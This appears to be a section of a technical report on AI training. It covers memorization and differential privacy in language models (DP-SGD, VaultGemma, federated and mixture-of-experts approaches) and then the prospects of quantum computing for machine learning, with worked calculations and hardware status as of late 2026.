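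Longer continuations distinguish training passages from others more clearly. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the passages thought to be outside the training text. That 0.04% was a single passage that turned out to be in the training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions other estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

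Memorization varies widely between books, which an average does not show. Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books, counting a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a later book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of another novel, *Killer Instinct*. Much of what a model has memorized is also very hard to extract. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

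*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work, which found that extractable memorization rises with model size and with repetition of the training text. Developers who respond to a shortage of text by training larger models and making more passes over the same text therefore also increase the risk of leaks.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the outcome of training. Take two training sets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other doesn't. Training involves chance, so each set could produce many different models. For any group of possible models, the guarantee is

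P(with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(without the person) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two training sets swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If training without a person's data had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that reveals some fact, training with it has at most a 7.4 in 1,000 chance, ignoring δ. The budget also limits what an attacker can infer. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data. However they study the model, they can become at most 73% sure that it was if ε is 1, and 88% sure if ε is 2. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection, although real attacks usually fall far short of the worst case.

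### How private training works

The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, changes how a model learns from each batch of examples. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a general version of it:

1. **Clip.** For each example, the algorithm computes the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how each parameter should change. If the length of this list, treated as an arrow, exceeds a limit such as 1, the algorithm shrinks it to that limit.
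2. **Average.** It averages the clipped gradients over the batch.
3. **Add noise.** It adds a random number to every entry of the average.
4. **Update.** It adjusts the parameters using the noisy average.

Suppose a model has two parameters and a batch has two examples, with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and is unchanged. Their average is (0.45, 0.20), and adding random noise of (0.05, −0.12) gives (0.50, 0.08), the gradient used to update the model.

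Clipping prevents any single example from shifting the sum of the gradients by more than a length of 1, and the noise hides shifts of that size. Each update uses some of the privacy budget, so longer training requires more noise per step to keep ε the same.

Larger batches reduce the noise in the average. As batches grow, the noise needed to hide one example in the sum changes little at first, so averaging over ten times as many examples leaves about a tenth of the noise. McKenna and colleagues call the noise left in the average the noise-batch ratio.

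### When more chips stop helping

McKenna and colleagues at Google trained BERT models of seven sizes, from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. BERT is an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words. They trained with 18 noise levels and also without noise, then used the results to predict the loss for other combinations of computing power, privacy budget and number of people in the data.

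The best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model for the same compute. At 10²² operations, the best private model in one set of predictions had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. A smaller model leaves more compute for large batches, which reduce the noise. For privacy budgets between 1 and 10, a good ratio is usually 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, instead of the standard 20. Choosing the settings well reduced the compute needed by a factor of 5 to 100, compared with settings a developer might otherwise have picked.

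More compute lowers the loss only up to a point, which depends on the privacy budget and the number of people in the data. With ε = 1 and 100 million people each contributing one passage of 512 tokens, the gains nearly stop at about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that many operations in about three days. After that, more GPUs would make almost no difference, and a developer would need data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee to lower the loss much further.

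The limit exists because larger batches use each person's data more often. According to the study, the batch size at which the returns diminish grows roughly as

number of people × √(ε / number of updates).

With 100 million people, ε = 1 and 16,000 updates, the useful batch size is about 800,000 examples. Larger batches use each person's data more often, so the algorithm has to add more noise, which cancels most of the benefit. Doubling the number of people doubles the useful batch size, as does quadrupling the privacy budget ε.

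Private training is therefore a direct test of the claim that hardware is enough, since a developer can hold the data and the privacy guarantee fixed and add only chips. The claim fails, but the test is harsh because a fixed data set also limits ordinary training. By the 20-to-1 rule, the same 51 billion tokens would suit an ordinary model of about 2.6 billion parameters trained with 8 × 10²⁰ operations, and further passes over the text would still help. Private training reaches its limit with at most an eighth of that compute and a model about 22 times smaller. Increasing two of compute, data and privacy budget together reduces the noise much more reliably than increasing one.

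These predictions rest on small models. The team also fixed the batch size at 1,024 examples during training and calculated the effect of larger batches. This method may understate the benefit of larger batches.

### VaultGemma

Google then used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction. The privacy budget was ε ≤ 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

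VaultGemma was trained with 100,000 updates of about 518,000 sequences each. This comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over a 13-trillion-token corpus. By the 6ND formula, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, more than half the compute of Chinchilla, which has 70 times as many parameters. The token count is about 2,700 times the number given by the 20-to-1 rule for a model of VaultGemma's size, though developers often exceed that ratio for small models.

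The table compares VaultGemma's test scores, in per cent, with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Sensible continuations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe it as comparable in usefulness to non-private models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 partly for a reason unrelated to privacy: it uses the older design and training text of Gemma 2. The large gap on general knowledge is expected given the privacy guarantee. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma learns essentially nothing about a fact that appears in only one training sequence. Many trivia answers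 are rare in the training text.

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples and found no memorization, even counting near copies, whereas all its ordinary Gemma models showed some. The formal guarantee protects a sequence, not a person, so someone whose details appear in many sequences gets much less protection. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times. Privacy budgets add up across copies, so a passage that appears seven times has an ε of up to 14, and e¹⁴ is over a million.

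More chips might well have improved VaultGemma. Its corpus contains about 13 billion sequences, so by the rule of thumb above, the returns from larger batches would start to diminish only at about 57 million sequences, roughly 110 times the batch size Google used. For a hospital network with a million patients, the same rule puts that point at only about 8,000 records, with ε = 1 and 16,000 updates. Extra hardware therefore helps least with small collections of sensitive records, which most need protection.

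VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model that anyone has publicly reported training privately from scratch. *JAX-Privacy* (February 2026), a paper on Google's software for private training, named it as the company's example of private pretraining. In a Google talk that June, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still presented it as evidence that the method works at production scale.

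Google has gone further with fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from a smaller, specialized data set. It has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters. A developer can pretrain on public text at full efficiency and apply differential privacy only to the sensitive records. The privacy guarantee then covers only those records, so the model may still reproduce personal details from its pretraining text.

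### Training on data that its owners keep

Differential privacy limits what a trained model reveals, but someone still has to handle the raw data during training. In federated learning, which Google introduced in 2016, the data stay on people's devices. Each phone downloads the current model, computes a gradient from its own data and sends the gradient to a server, which combines it with gradients from other phones. The model has to be small enough for a phone, and training has to wait for phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi.

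Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe Google's replacement for this system. It moves the training into secure hardware, a protected area of a server's processor that hides data from the server's operator and can prove which program it is running. It works as follows:

1. The phone checks that the programs allowed to process its data appear in a public log, where outsiders can inspect them.
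2. It encrypts its data, ties them to that list of programs and uploads them.
3. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to a program on the list.
4. That program trains the model with differential privacy and releases only the noisy result.

Because the uploads arrive before training starts, the program can spread each phone's contributions evenly. In a test with an English keyboard model, no phone contributed to more than 3 of 5,000 updates, compared with up to 8 under the old system. The same privacy guarantee then required a noise setting of 5.16 instead of 9.54. For a Japanese model, the new system also collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days, whereas the old one had used 8.5 million in 38 days.

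Google tried the resulting English model in its Gboard keyboard, with 3.5 million devices in each group. People typed as fast as with the previous model and corrected its suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and the privacy budget was a third as large. But Google measures that budget on a different scale from ε. By a standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε fell by a little less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7.

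So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is 280,000 times larger than the largest of these. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will need GPUs inside the secure hardware and faster communication between its parts. They also acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses.

### Models assembled from separate parts

Organizations can also train parts of a model separately and share only the parameters. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture-of-experts model. It was designed with hospitals and financial firms in mind, since laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe restrict how they share data.

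Each data owner starts with the same public model of 7 billion parameters and adds a new expert next to the original one. The owner trains the new expert and its entry in the router, keeps everything else frozen, and shares only what it has trained. Because every expert is trained alongside the same frozen model, the experts can also work together. An owner can withdraw by having its expert removed, which eliminates the influence of its data without retraining.

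In a test with one public and three separate data sets, a model trained on the public data averaged 36.9 points over a range of benchmarks. A combined model that kept the data sets apart averaged 47.8, and a model trained on all the data together, with about twice the compute, reached 51.5. Keeping the data apart preserved about three quarters of the gain over the public model.

The full version has seven separate data sets and 37 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but their average scores rise by 24% in this version (42.4 to 52.4) and by 30% in the smaller test. Much of the rise comes from mathematics (8.2 to 48.5) and programming (1.1 to 17.2), while the score on the MMLU exam questions rose from 55.9 to 60.4. Shi and colleagues also simulated the data owners, using news, Reddit posts, code and similar text in place of closed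 data, so nobody yet knows how much real hospital or bank records would add.

This method does not guarantee privacy. When the team prompted the combined model ten times with the opening of each of 10,000 mathematical documents from its training data, it reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on them. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the experts with differential privacy, which would bring back the drawbacks described above.

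Later papers, each proposing an alternative, criticize other parts of the design:

- *MetaMoE* (2026) objects that an expert's router entry reveals the average content of the private data. FlexOlmo's owners adjust that entry in training before sharing it, so outsiders don't see the exact average, but nothing guarantees that the adjustment hides it.
- *DistMoE* (2026) finds that the separately trained router entries are not comparable with one another, so the combined model may choose the wrong expert.
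- *FlexMoRE* (2026) points out that full-size experts need a lot of accelerator memory, and makes some of them smaller.

### How much useful private text is there?

Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, argue that AI is limited by access to data rather than by a real shortage of it. They estimate that the world holds 180 zettabytes of digitized data, while the largest training set they found, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, holds about 180 terabytes. That is a billionfold difference, a thousand times the figure in their title. They propose that data owners should control which of a model's answers draw on their data and earn money whenever it contributes, as musicians earn royalties. Both work for OpenMined, an organization that promotes such systems.

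The 180 zettabytes include everything that people and companies have digitized, such as sensor readings and financial transactions. An hour of high-definition video takes up roughly 3 gigabytes, as much as 500 million tokens of text at Trask and Strahm's conversion rate of 6 bytes per token. Trask and Strahm don't estimate how much of the total is text, how much of that text is duplicated, or how much would improve a model, so their ratio is of little use for estimating the supply of training data for language models.

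The supply of private text could still be large. Only one byte in 75 million would have to be useful, unduplicated private text to match the roughly 400 trillion tokens of effective public text. That total is about 37,500 words from each of the world's 8 billion people, or 100 words a day for a year. Emails, messages and office documents could plausibly add up to that, and perhaps to ten times as much over a decade, but a million times as much looks impossible for text that people write. Demand grows about 2.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase in supply would cover about three years of growth.

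Trask and Strahm's point about quality is stronger, because organizations check the health records and supply-chain data they depend on, and little of this data is on the web. Even a modest amount could help a model for medicine or logistics, but much of it is tables and measurements, which may be less useful for a general language model.

Trask and Strahm are too optimistic about the overhead of protecting private data, which they compare to that of encryption on ordinary websites. The comparison may be fair for encrypting data and running programs in secure hardware, but they also want differential privacy throughout. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, took more than half of Chinchilla's compute and performs roughly like GPT-2. If private text becomes available, it will make GPUs and TPUs more valuable, because Trask and Strahm say that training on 10 to 100 times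 more data would take 10 to 100 times more compute, and protecting the data would add to that.

GPT-4, Kimi K3 and the other leading models described here came with no formal privacy guarantee for their training text, so such guarantees are not necessary for progress. But those models learned mainly from public text, so their success is little evidence of what developers will do when it runs short. Even then, developers may not need differential privacy, because they can license closed collections or train on their customers' conversations under ordinary terms of service. Differential privacy would help most with records that people would not share on the strength of a contract or promise alone.

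## What quantum computers can and cannot do for machine learning

A quantum computer performs each operation far more slowly than an ordinary chip, so it is faster overall only when a quantum algorithm needs far fewer operations. For matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the training of a language model, a quantum computer would not be faster at any realistic size, so the forecast should not count quantum computers simply as more computing power alongside GPUs and TPUs. Researchers have proved large quantum advantages for some other kinds of learning, and the most important of these proofs is from April 2026.

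### Qubits, measurement and errors

A bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit consists of two numbers, called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition. A measurement always gives 0 or 1, and the square of each amplitude is the probability of that result. A qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 has a 36% probability of giving 0 and a 64% probability of giving 1. The measurement destroys the superposition, so nobody can read the amplitudes directly.

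Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Fifty qubits therefore have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and a single operation can change all of them. A quantum computer can put every answer into a superposition, but a measurement then returns only one at random, so it is misleading to say, as popular accounts often do, that the computer tries every answer at once. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, which is possible because amplitudes can be negative. Researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. Fifty qubits also can't be used to store 10¹⁵ numbers, because a theorem known as Holevo's bound shows that nobody can retrieve more than 50 bits from them.

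Qubits are also unreliable. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) reports that on superconducting chips, one of the most common kinds, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 operations goes wrong. Ordinary computers guard against errors by keeping several copies of the data and using the majority value, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied. Instead, as Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* explains, a group of physical qubits together holds one logical qubit. Extra qubits check whether neighbouring qubits are still in the right relation to each other, without revealing the state they hold. A mismatch shows where an error probably happened.

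If the physical qubits are accurate enough, larger groups make fewer errors. For the surface code, the leading scheme for superconducting chips, the threshold is an error rate of about 1%. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula for the number of physical qubits per logical qubit:

[4 × log(√10 × p/p_L) / log(0.01/p) + 1]².

Here p is the physical error rate and p_L is the target error rate. For p = 0.001 and p_L = 10⁻¹⁸, the formula gives about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. For p = 0.0001 and the same p_L, it gives about 900.

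### Slow operations

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that quantum computers are about 10¹³ times slower than GPUs for the same money. They multiply three factors: 10³ for slower operations, 10² for error correction and 10⁸ for the extra parallel work a dollar buys on GPUs.

Cloud prices support the same conclusion. A superconducting processor performs about 2 million operations a second, or about 20,000 after error correction, and IBM charges $1.60 a second for a 27-qubit processor. Allowing for operations on several qubits at once, a dollar buys roughly 10⁵ error-corrected operations. At $3 an hour per GPU, a dollar rents 1,200 H100 GPUs for one second, in which they perform about 10¹⁸ operations.

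A quantum algorithm has to save enough steps to make up for this. The best-known general saving comes from Grover's algorithm, which finds an item in an unsorted list of N in about √N steps instead of N. It breaks even when

10¹³ × √N = N, so N = 10²⁶.

Below that size, GPUs are cheaper. At that size, the search takes about three years on either GPUs or a quantum computer, at a dollar a second. In a month, the quantum computer can search about 7 × 10²² items, which GPUs at the same price would search in 19 hours.

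For matrices with N rows and N columns, the usual method takes about N³ steps, and the quantum method that Gundlach and colleagues consider takes about N². The two methods break even when 10¹³ × N² = N³, or N = 10¹³. The matrices in large language models have dimensions near 10⁴, where the quantum method would be at a billion-fold disadvantage. A matrix of the break-even size would have 10²⁶ entries. At one byte each, that is over 500 times the 180 zettabytes that OpenMined's researchers give for all the world's digitized data.

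This calculation ignores precision and logarithms, both of which raise the break-even size. With precision included, the number of quantum steps is about N²/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so an error of one in a thousand would raise the break-even size to 10¹⁶.

The table applies the same slowdown to four tasks.

| Task | Ordinary steps | Quantum steps | Break-even N | N in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
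| Searching a list of N training settings | N | √N | 10²⁶ | several hundred |
| Multiplying N × N matrices | N³ | N² | 10¹³ | about 10⁴ |
| Comparing N tokens with one another (attention) | N² | N^1.5 | 10²⁶ | up to about 10⁶ |
| Sorting N items into clusters | N | log N | 5 × 10¹⁴ | about 10¹³ |

Only clustering comes close to being useful. Developers use it to find duplicates and choose training text, so a quantum version might one day help prepare data. Gundlach and colleagues call quantum clustering promising, but only if the data fall into clear clusters and the computer has a kind of memory that nobody has built at scale.

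The factor of 10¹³ is a rough estimate. It favors quantum computers because it counts one quantum gate as equal to a whole multiplication on a GPU, though each multiplication would take hundreds of gates. But it may also be biased against them because it uses today's prices for scarce research machines. If quantum computing became 10,000 times cheaper relative to GPUs, the break-even size for matrices would still be 10⁹.

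Most of the gap comes from parallel work. Without the factor of 10⁸, a quantum computer would break even at a matrix size of 10⁵, only about ten times the size of those in real models. A quantum computer would therefore need faster logical qubits and an enormous number of them working in parallel. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the growth rates and constants in their forecast, the break-even date for matrix multiplication was almost always after 2050. They concede that GPU progress may stall in the 2030s and that photonic quantum computers, which use light, might be much faster than superconducting ones.

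### Loading the data

Many quantum algorithms assume that the computer can look up many pieces of data in superposition, which requires hardware called quantum random access memory (QRAM). Without QRAM, the computer has to read N items one by one. That takes about N steps, which cancels a speedup from N to √N or log N.

The leading design, the bucket brigade, stores the data at the ends of a tree's branches. For a trillion items the tree has 40 levels, and a lookup has to activate only a few switches on each level. But the hardware still needs about a trillion switches. Correcting errors in all of them would take about as much work as reading the whole data set, so the design works only if the switches are accurate enough without correction.

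The accuracy the switches need depends on the algorithm. Grover's search makes about √N lookups to search N items, or a million for a trillion items, so the error rate per switch would have to be well below one in a million. Other algorithms, including some for solving equations, make fewer lookups and tolerate more errors. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that such limits may restrict QRAM to around 2⁴⁰ items (about a trillion), which is smaller than every break-even size in the table.

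Getting results out is a problem too. A quantum algorithm may produce a state whose amplitudes encode the N numbers of an answer, but each measurement reveals very little about them, and recovering all N takes at least about N runs. Training a language model produces billions of parameter values, so reading them out this way would take billions of runs or more.

### Speedups with conditions attached

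Some quantum algorithms are exponentially faster than the usual methods, which would overcome even a slowdown of 10¹³. The most famous is HHL, named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, which solves N linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with a power of log N. Many proposals for quantum machine learning rely on it. But HHL is this fast only if the data can be accessed quickly, the matrix of equations is sparse (mostly zeros) and the user wants only a summary of the solution.

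For HHL to be fast, the equations must also be well-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data don't change the solution much. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 are not well-conditioned. Their solution is x = 1, y = 1, but changing the last number to 2.002 moves it to x = 0, y = 2.

Proposals for training neural networks this way have further conditions. One requires sparse parameters and small learning rates. Another works for extremely wide networks, and its inventors checked its conditions on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. This second method gives the answers a trained network would give but not the parameters, so nobody could copy the network to a GPU. Gundlach and colleagues are "highly skeptical" of all exponential speedups for training.

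Some claimed quantum speedups disappeared when someone found a better ordinary algorithm. The best-known example in 2018 was a quantum method for recommending products, which seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary one. Ewin Tang, then 18, tried to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match it, but instead found one fast enough to remove the exponential advantage. Aaronson called the result striking in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*. The quantum method needed the data stored in a special tree structure. Tang showed that an ordinary program using the same structure can quickly pick entries at random, favoring the largest, and that such a sample is enough for a good recommendation.

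Researchers call this dequantization, and it has since removed the exponential advantage from several other algorithms. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) uses the analysis of huge data sets as an example of how an apparent quantum advantage can be deceptive. A fair comparison must give the quantum and classical computers equally convenient access to the data.

A theorem from November 2026 rules out one class of quantum speedups. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it concerns yes-or-no questions about a huge number of random bits, which a computer looks up as needed. If a quantum computer can answer such a question with few lookups, an ordinary computer can answer it for most inputs with at most polynomially more. Some bit always has a noticeable influence on the answer, so an ordinary program can look up that bit, then the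 next influential one, until the answer is practically settled. The start-up Physical Superintelligence obtained the proof with an internal Claude model.

The theorem doesn't affect quantum algorithms for breaking codes or simulating molecules. Real training data aren't random bits, so whether quantum computers can greatly speed up machine learning remains an open question. But a large speedup for a yes-or-no question requires structure in the data that a quantum algorithm can exploit.

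### Quantum neural networks

Researchers can build networks out of quantum operations instead of using quantum computers to speed up ordinary neural networks. Each operation has an adjustable setting, such as the angle of a rotation, which serves as a parameter. The quantum computer runs the network, a measurement gives the prediction, and an ordinary computer changes the settings to reduce the error.

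Training follows the gradient, as in an ordinary network, but in large circuits the gradient is often almost zero nearly everywhere. This problem is called a barren plateau. An n-qubit circuit with random settings spreads its state over all 2ⁿ amplitudes, so changing one setting barely affects the average measurement. In the standard analysis, the typical gradient shrinks as 2^(−n/2).

Each run gives one random result, so measuring a gradient of size g takes about 1/g² runs, just as detecting a 1% bias in a coin takes about 10,000 tosses. With 50 qubits, that means about 10¹⁵ runs, which would take more than 30 years at a million runs a second. A quantum network also can't simply compute all its gradients in one backward pass, as an ordinary network can, because its intermediate states can't be copied and measuring them changes them.

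Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit. But in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026), Google researchers Tomašev, McClean and Bausch point out that easily trained circuits are sometimes also easy to simulate on an ordinary computer, which would make the quantum computer unnecessary. They cite an exception, a 2025 experiment with trainable quantum models whose outputs are beyond the reach of ordinary computers, though nobody needs those outputs yet.

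In a 2024 benchmarking study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, many quantum networks showed little or no advantage over ordinary models. This is weaker evidence against quantum networks than it looks, because deep learning advanced mostly by experiment rather than proof, and nobody can run the equivalent experiments on quantum networks until large, reliable quantum computers exist.

### An exponential saving in memory

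The best result in favour of quantum machine learning deals directly with the loading problem. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can learn from a stream of ordinary data when a classical computer would need exponentially more memory to do the same. The researchers work at Caltech, MIT, Google and the quantum company Oratomic.

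Their classification theorem covers N labelled items, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, each described by D features, such as the words it might contain. A quantum computer whose size grows only as a power of log D can learn to label new items from about N samples. No ordinary machine with a memory of D^0.99 or less can do this with the same number of samples. If D is a trillion, log₂ D is about 40, while D^0.99 is about 760 billion. A second theorem covers dimension reduction, which summarizes each item in one number that captures as much of the variation as possible. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, an ordinary machine with too little memory needs vastly more samples.

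The method, quantum oracle sketching, never stores the data set:

1. A sample arrives. The computer rotates the amplitude that belongs to that sample by a small angle and discards the sample.
2. After many samples, the small rotations add up to nearly the same operation that a perfect QRAM lookup would have performed.
3. A quantum algorithm for linear equations uses this operation as its access to the data. It builds each further lookup from fresh samples.
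4. The computer repeats the process and measures the final states in randomly chosen ways. From the results, an ordinary program builds a small model that can label any number of new items.

Suppose there are 8 possible entries, and the lookup should reverse the sign of those labelled 1 by rotating their amplitudes 180°. With 8,000 random samples, each entry turns up about 1,000 times, so each sample of an entry labelled 1 should add 0.18° to its rotation. The counts vary randomly by about 3%, which causes an error of about 6° in each rotation. Taking more samples reduces this error.

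In general, an algorithm that makes Q lookups and tolerates a total error of ε needs on the order of NQ²/ε samples, so making ten times as many lookups takes a hundred times as many samples. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method of building the lookups from random samples can improve on this scaling.

The proof that ordinary machines fail uses data in which each useful clue is spread over a block of about N samples. A machine has to store part of one block until the next arrives. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, so it gets at most about S × M/N bits of useful information from M samples. If the task needs more, only a larger memory or more samples will help. The proof relies only on quantum mechanics, and it holds even if the ordinary machine has unlimited time. By contrast, nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large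 numbers quickly.

Zhao and colleagues then estimated the memory saving for film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and for measurements of gene activity in single blood cells. At equal accuracy, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. If each logical qubit and each number stored by an ordinary computer counts as one unit of memory, ordinary methods that keep the full data set needed up to a million times as many units, and ordinary streaming methods about 10,000 times as many.

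The team calculated the quantum figures on an ordinary computer. Simulating the full circuits would have been too hard, so the team predicted their accuracy from the theorems. It also gave every method all the samples and time it needed.

### Why less memory does not mean faster training

The theorems cover linear models, in which each feature has one weight and the prediction depends on the weighted sum. They don't cover language models, which pass their input through many layers with nonlinear steps between them. The theorems also assume that each item has only a few nonzero features, that the equations are well-conditioned after a standard adjustment, and that new items lie clearly on one side of the boundary between the classes. For dimension reduction, one direction of variation must stand out, and the user needs a rough idea of it in advance.

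The result is "a memory compression, not a speedup", as the Substack writer amithagar put it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary machine with enough memory takes a comparable number of steps and may finish sooner in practice because each step is quicker. A quantum computer performing 10⁵ logical operations a second would take nearly five years to read the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train Kimi K2, even if each token needed only one operation. Parallel processing might shorten this, since many of the rotations can be done in any order.

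Ordinary memory is also cheap. Storing 60 million numbers (a million times 60) takes about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily on a phone. A language model in training already reads its text as a stream, and the chips use their memory for the parameters and the calculations in progress, so a method that avoids storing the data set would free very little memory.

Zhao agrees about language models, writing in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for them. His examples are experiments that produce more data than anyone can store. The Large Hadron Collider, for instance, generates petabytes an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. Such experiments fit the theorems much better, but one petabyte an hour is about 280 billion bytes a second, so a quantum computer would have to become millions of times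 faster to keep up.

The proof also doesn't guarantee the advantage seen in the simulations. It shows that no ordinary algorithm with a small memory can handle every data set that meets the conditions, but an algorithm designed for film reviews only has to handle film reviews, which may be much easier. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with general-purpose algorithms and left specialized ones for later. *Quantum advantage on classical data real progress real caveats*, a reply from April 2026, praises the theory but makes this objection, and adds that nobody has shown the advantage on real hardware.

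Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, examined what a computer would need to run quantum oracle sketching. The quantum state has to last until the whole data stream has been processed, and the computer has to accept new data in the middle of a calculation. Most current machines run complete programs submitted in advance, so Markidis tested an offline version, in which an ordinary computer first collects the samples and then builds the circuit from them. This version loses the proven saving in memory.

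Markidis tested the method by matching DNA sequences that descended from the same parent. In an error-free simulation with 32 sequences, it found a correct match 99% of the time from 8,192 samples, about half the number of short DNA fragments in the data. This is encouraging because it means the answer can be right even when the lookup is inaccurate. But the method needs large circuits. Even with 8 shorter sequences, 1,024 samples and repeated samples merged, the smallest circuit needed 398,000 two-qubit gates. At one error per 1,000 gates, a run would contain about 400 errors.

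### Learning from quantum data

Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are quantum states, for example from a sensor or a physics experiment. A conventional approach has to measure each state and then analyse the results, whereas a quantum computer can process the state before measuring it, which allows a measurement suited to the question.

In May 2026, Danaci, Patel and colleagues asked in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* whether this advantage survives on machines without error correction. In their task, each quantum state encodes a long list of zeros and ones in the signs of its amplitudes, and the learner has to say whether two entries a certain distance apart are equal. A quantum learner can work out the distance from training examples and then use a circuit that makes the two amplitudes interfere, so it needs only one copy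 of a new state. A learner that measures first must choose its measurement before it knows the distance, so most of what it records is irrelevant.

At a million measurements a second, the measure-first learner would need months or even years to match the quantum learner on 30 to 40 noisy qubits. Danaci and colleagues gave the measure-first learner unlimited ordinary computing power, so GPUs couldn't close the gap. But these results also come from simulations, with circuits of up to 22 qubits extrapolated to larger ones. The team calls the task contrived and chose it because earlier researchers had proved a quantum advantage for it. The result makes a demonstration on near-term hardware plausible, but the task's data are quantum states, unlike web pages and books.

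### The machines of late 2026

Error correction has improved quickly. In October 2026, the company Quantinuum used 73 physical qubits to protect a logical qubit, which failed in about one of every 200,000 rounds of checks (Hughes, 2026, *A new record in quantum error correction*). The logical qubit stored information but did no calculation.

Quantum computers that do calculate have weaker protection against errors. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran HHL and an optimization algorithm on error-corrected qubits. The largest optimization run used 12 logical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, but the teams did not show that the whole calculation was protected. Ivezic (2026) explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms with a code that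 detects errors but can't correct them.

The largest of these numbers comes from a sampling experiment with 70 logical qubits by IBM and the University of Chicago. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes the experiment, which reduced the effective error about tenfold by discarding runs in which the checks found a mistake. Discarding works for short calculations, but if each step has a 1% chance of a detected error, only about one run in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps.

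Speed and accuracy also conflict. Quantinuum's processors use trapped ions, which make fewer errors than superconducting qubits but, according to Gundlach and colleagues, are orders of magnitude slower. This trade-off suits algorithms with exponential savings, but it further raises the problem size at which the others break even.

IBM has the most detailed roadmap. IBM (2026) says its next processor, Nighthawk r3, will accurately run 10,000 quantum gates, about a fortieth of what Markidis's smallest circuit needed. The chip has 520 physical qubits, and IBM plans to link two of these chips in 2027 (Ramesh, 2026, *IBM expands quantum roadmap with 520-qubit Nighthawk processor*). In 2029 IBM plans to deliver Starling, a fault-tolerant machine designed to run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits (EconoTimes, *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*).

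IBM (2026) announced in October that it had reached the third stage of a programme in which independent experts test for DARPA, the American defence research agency, whether a company can build a fault-tolerant quantum computer. The company also plans to invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years.

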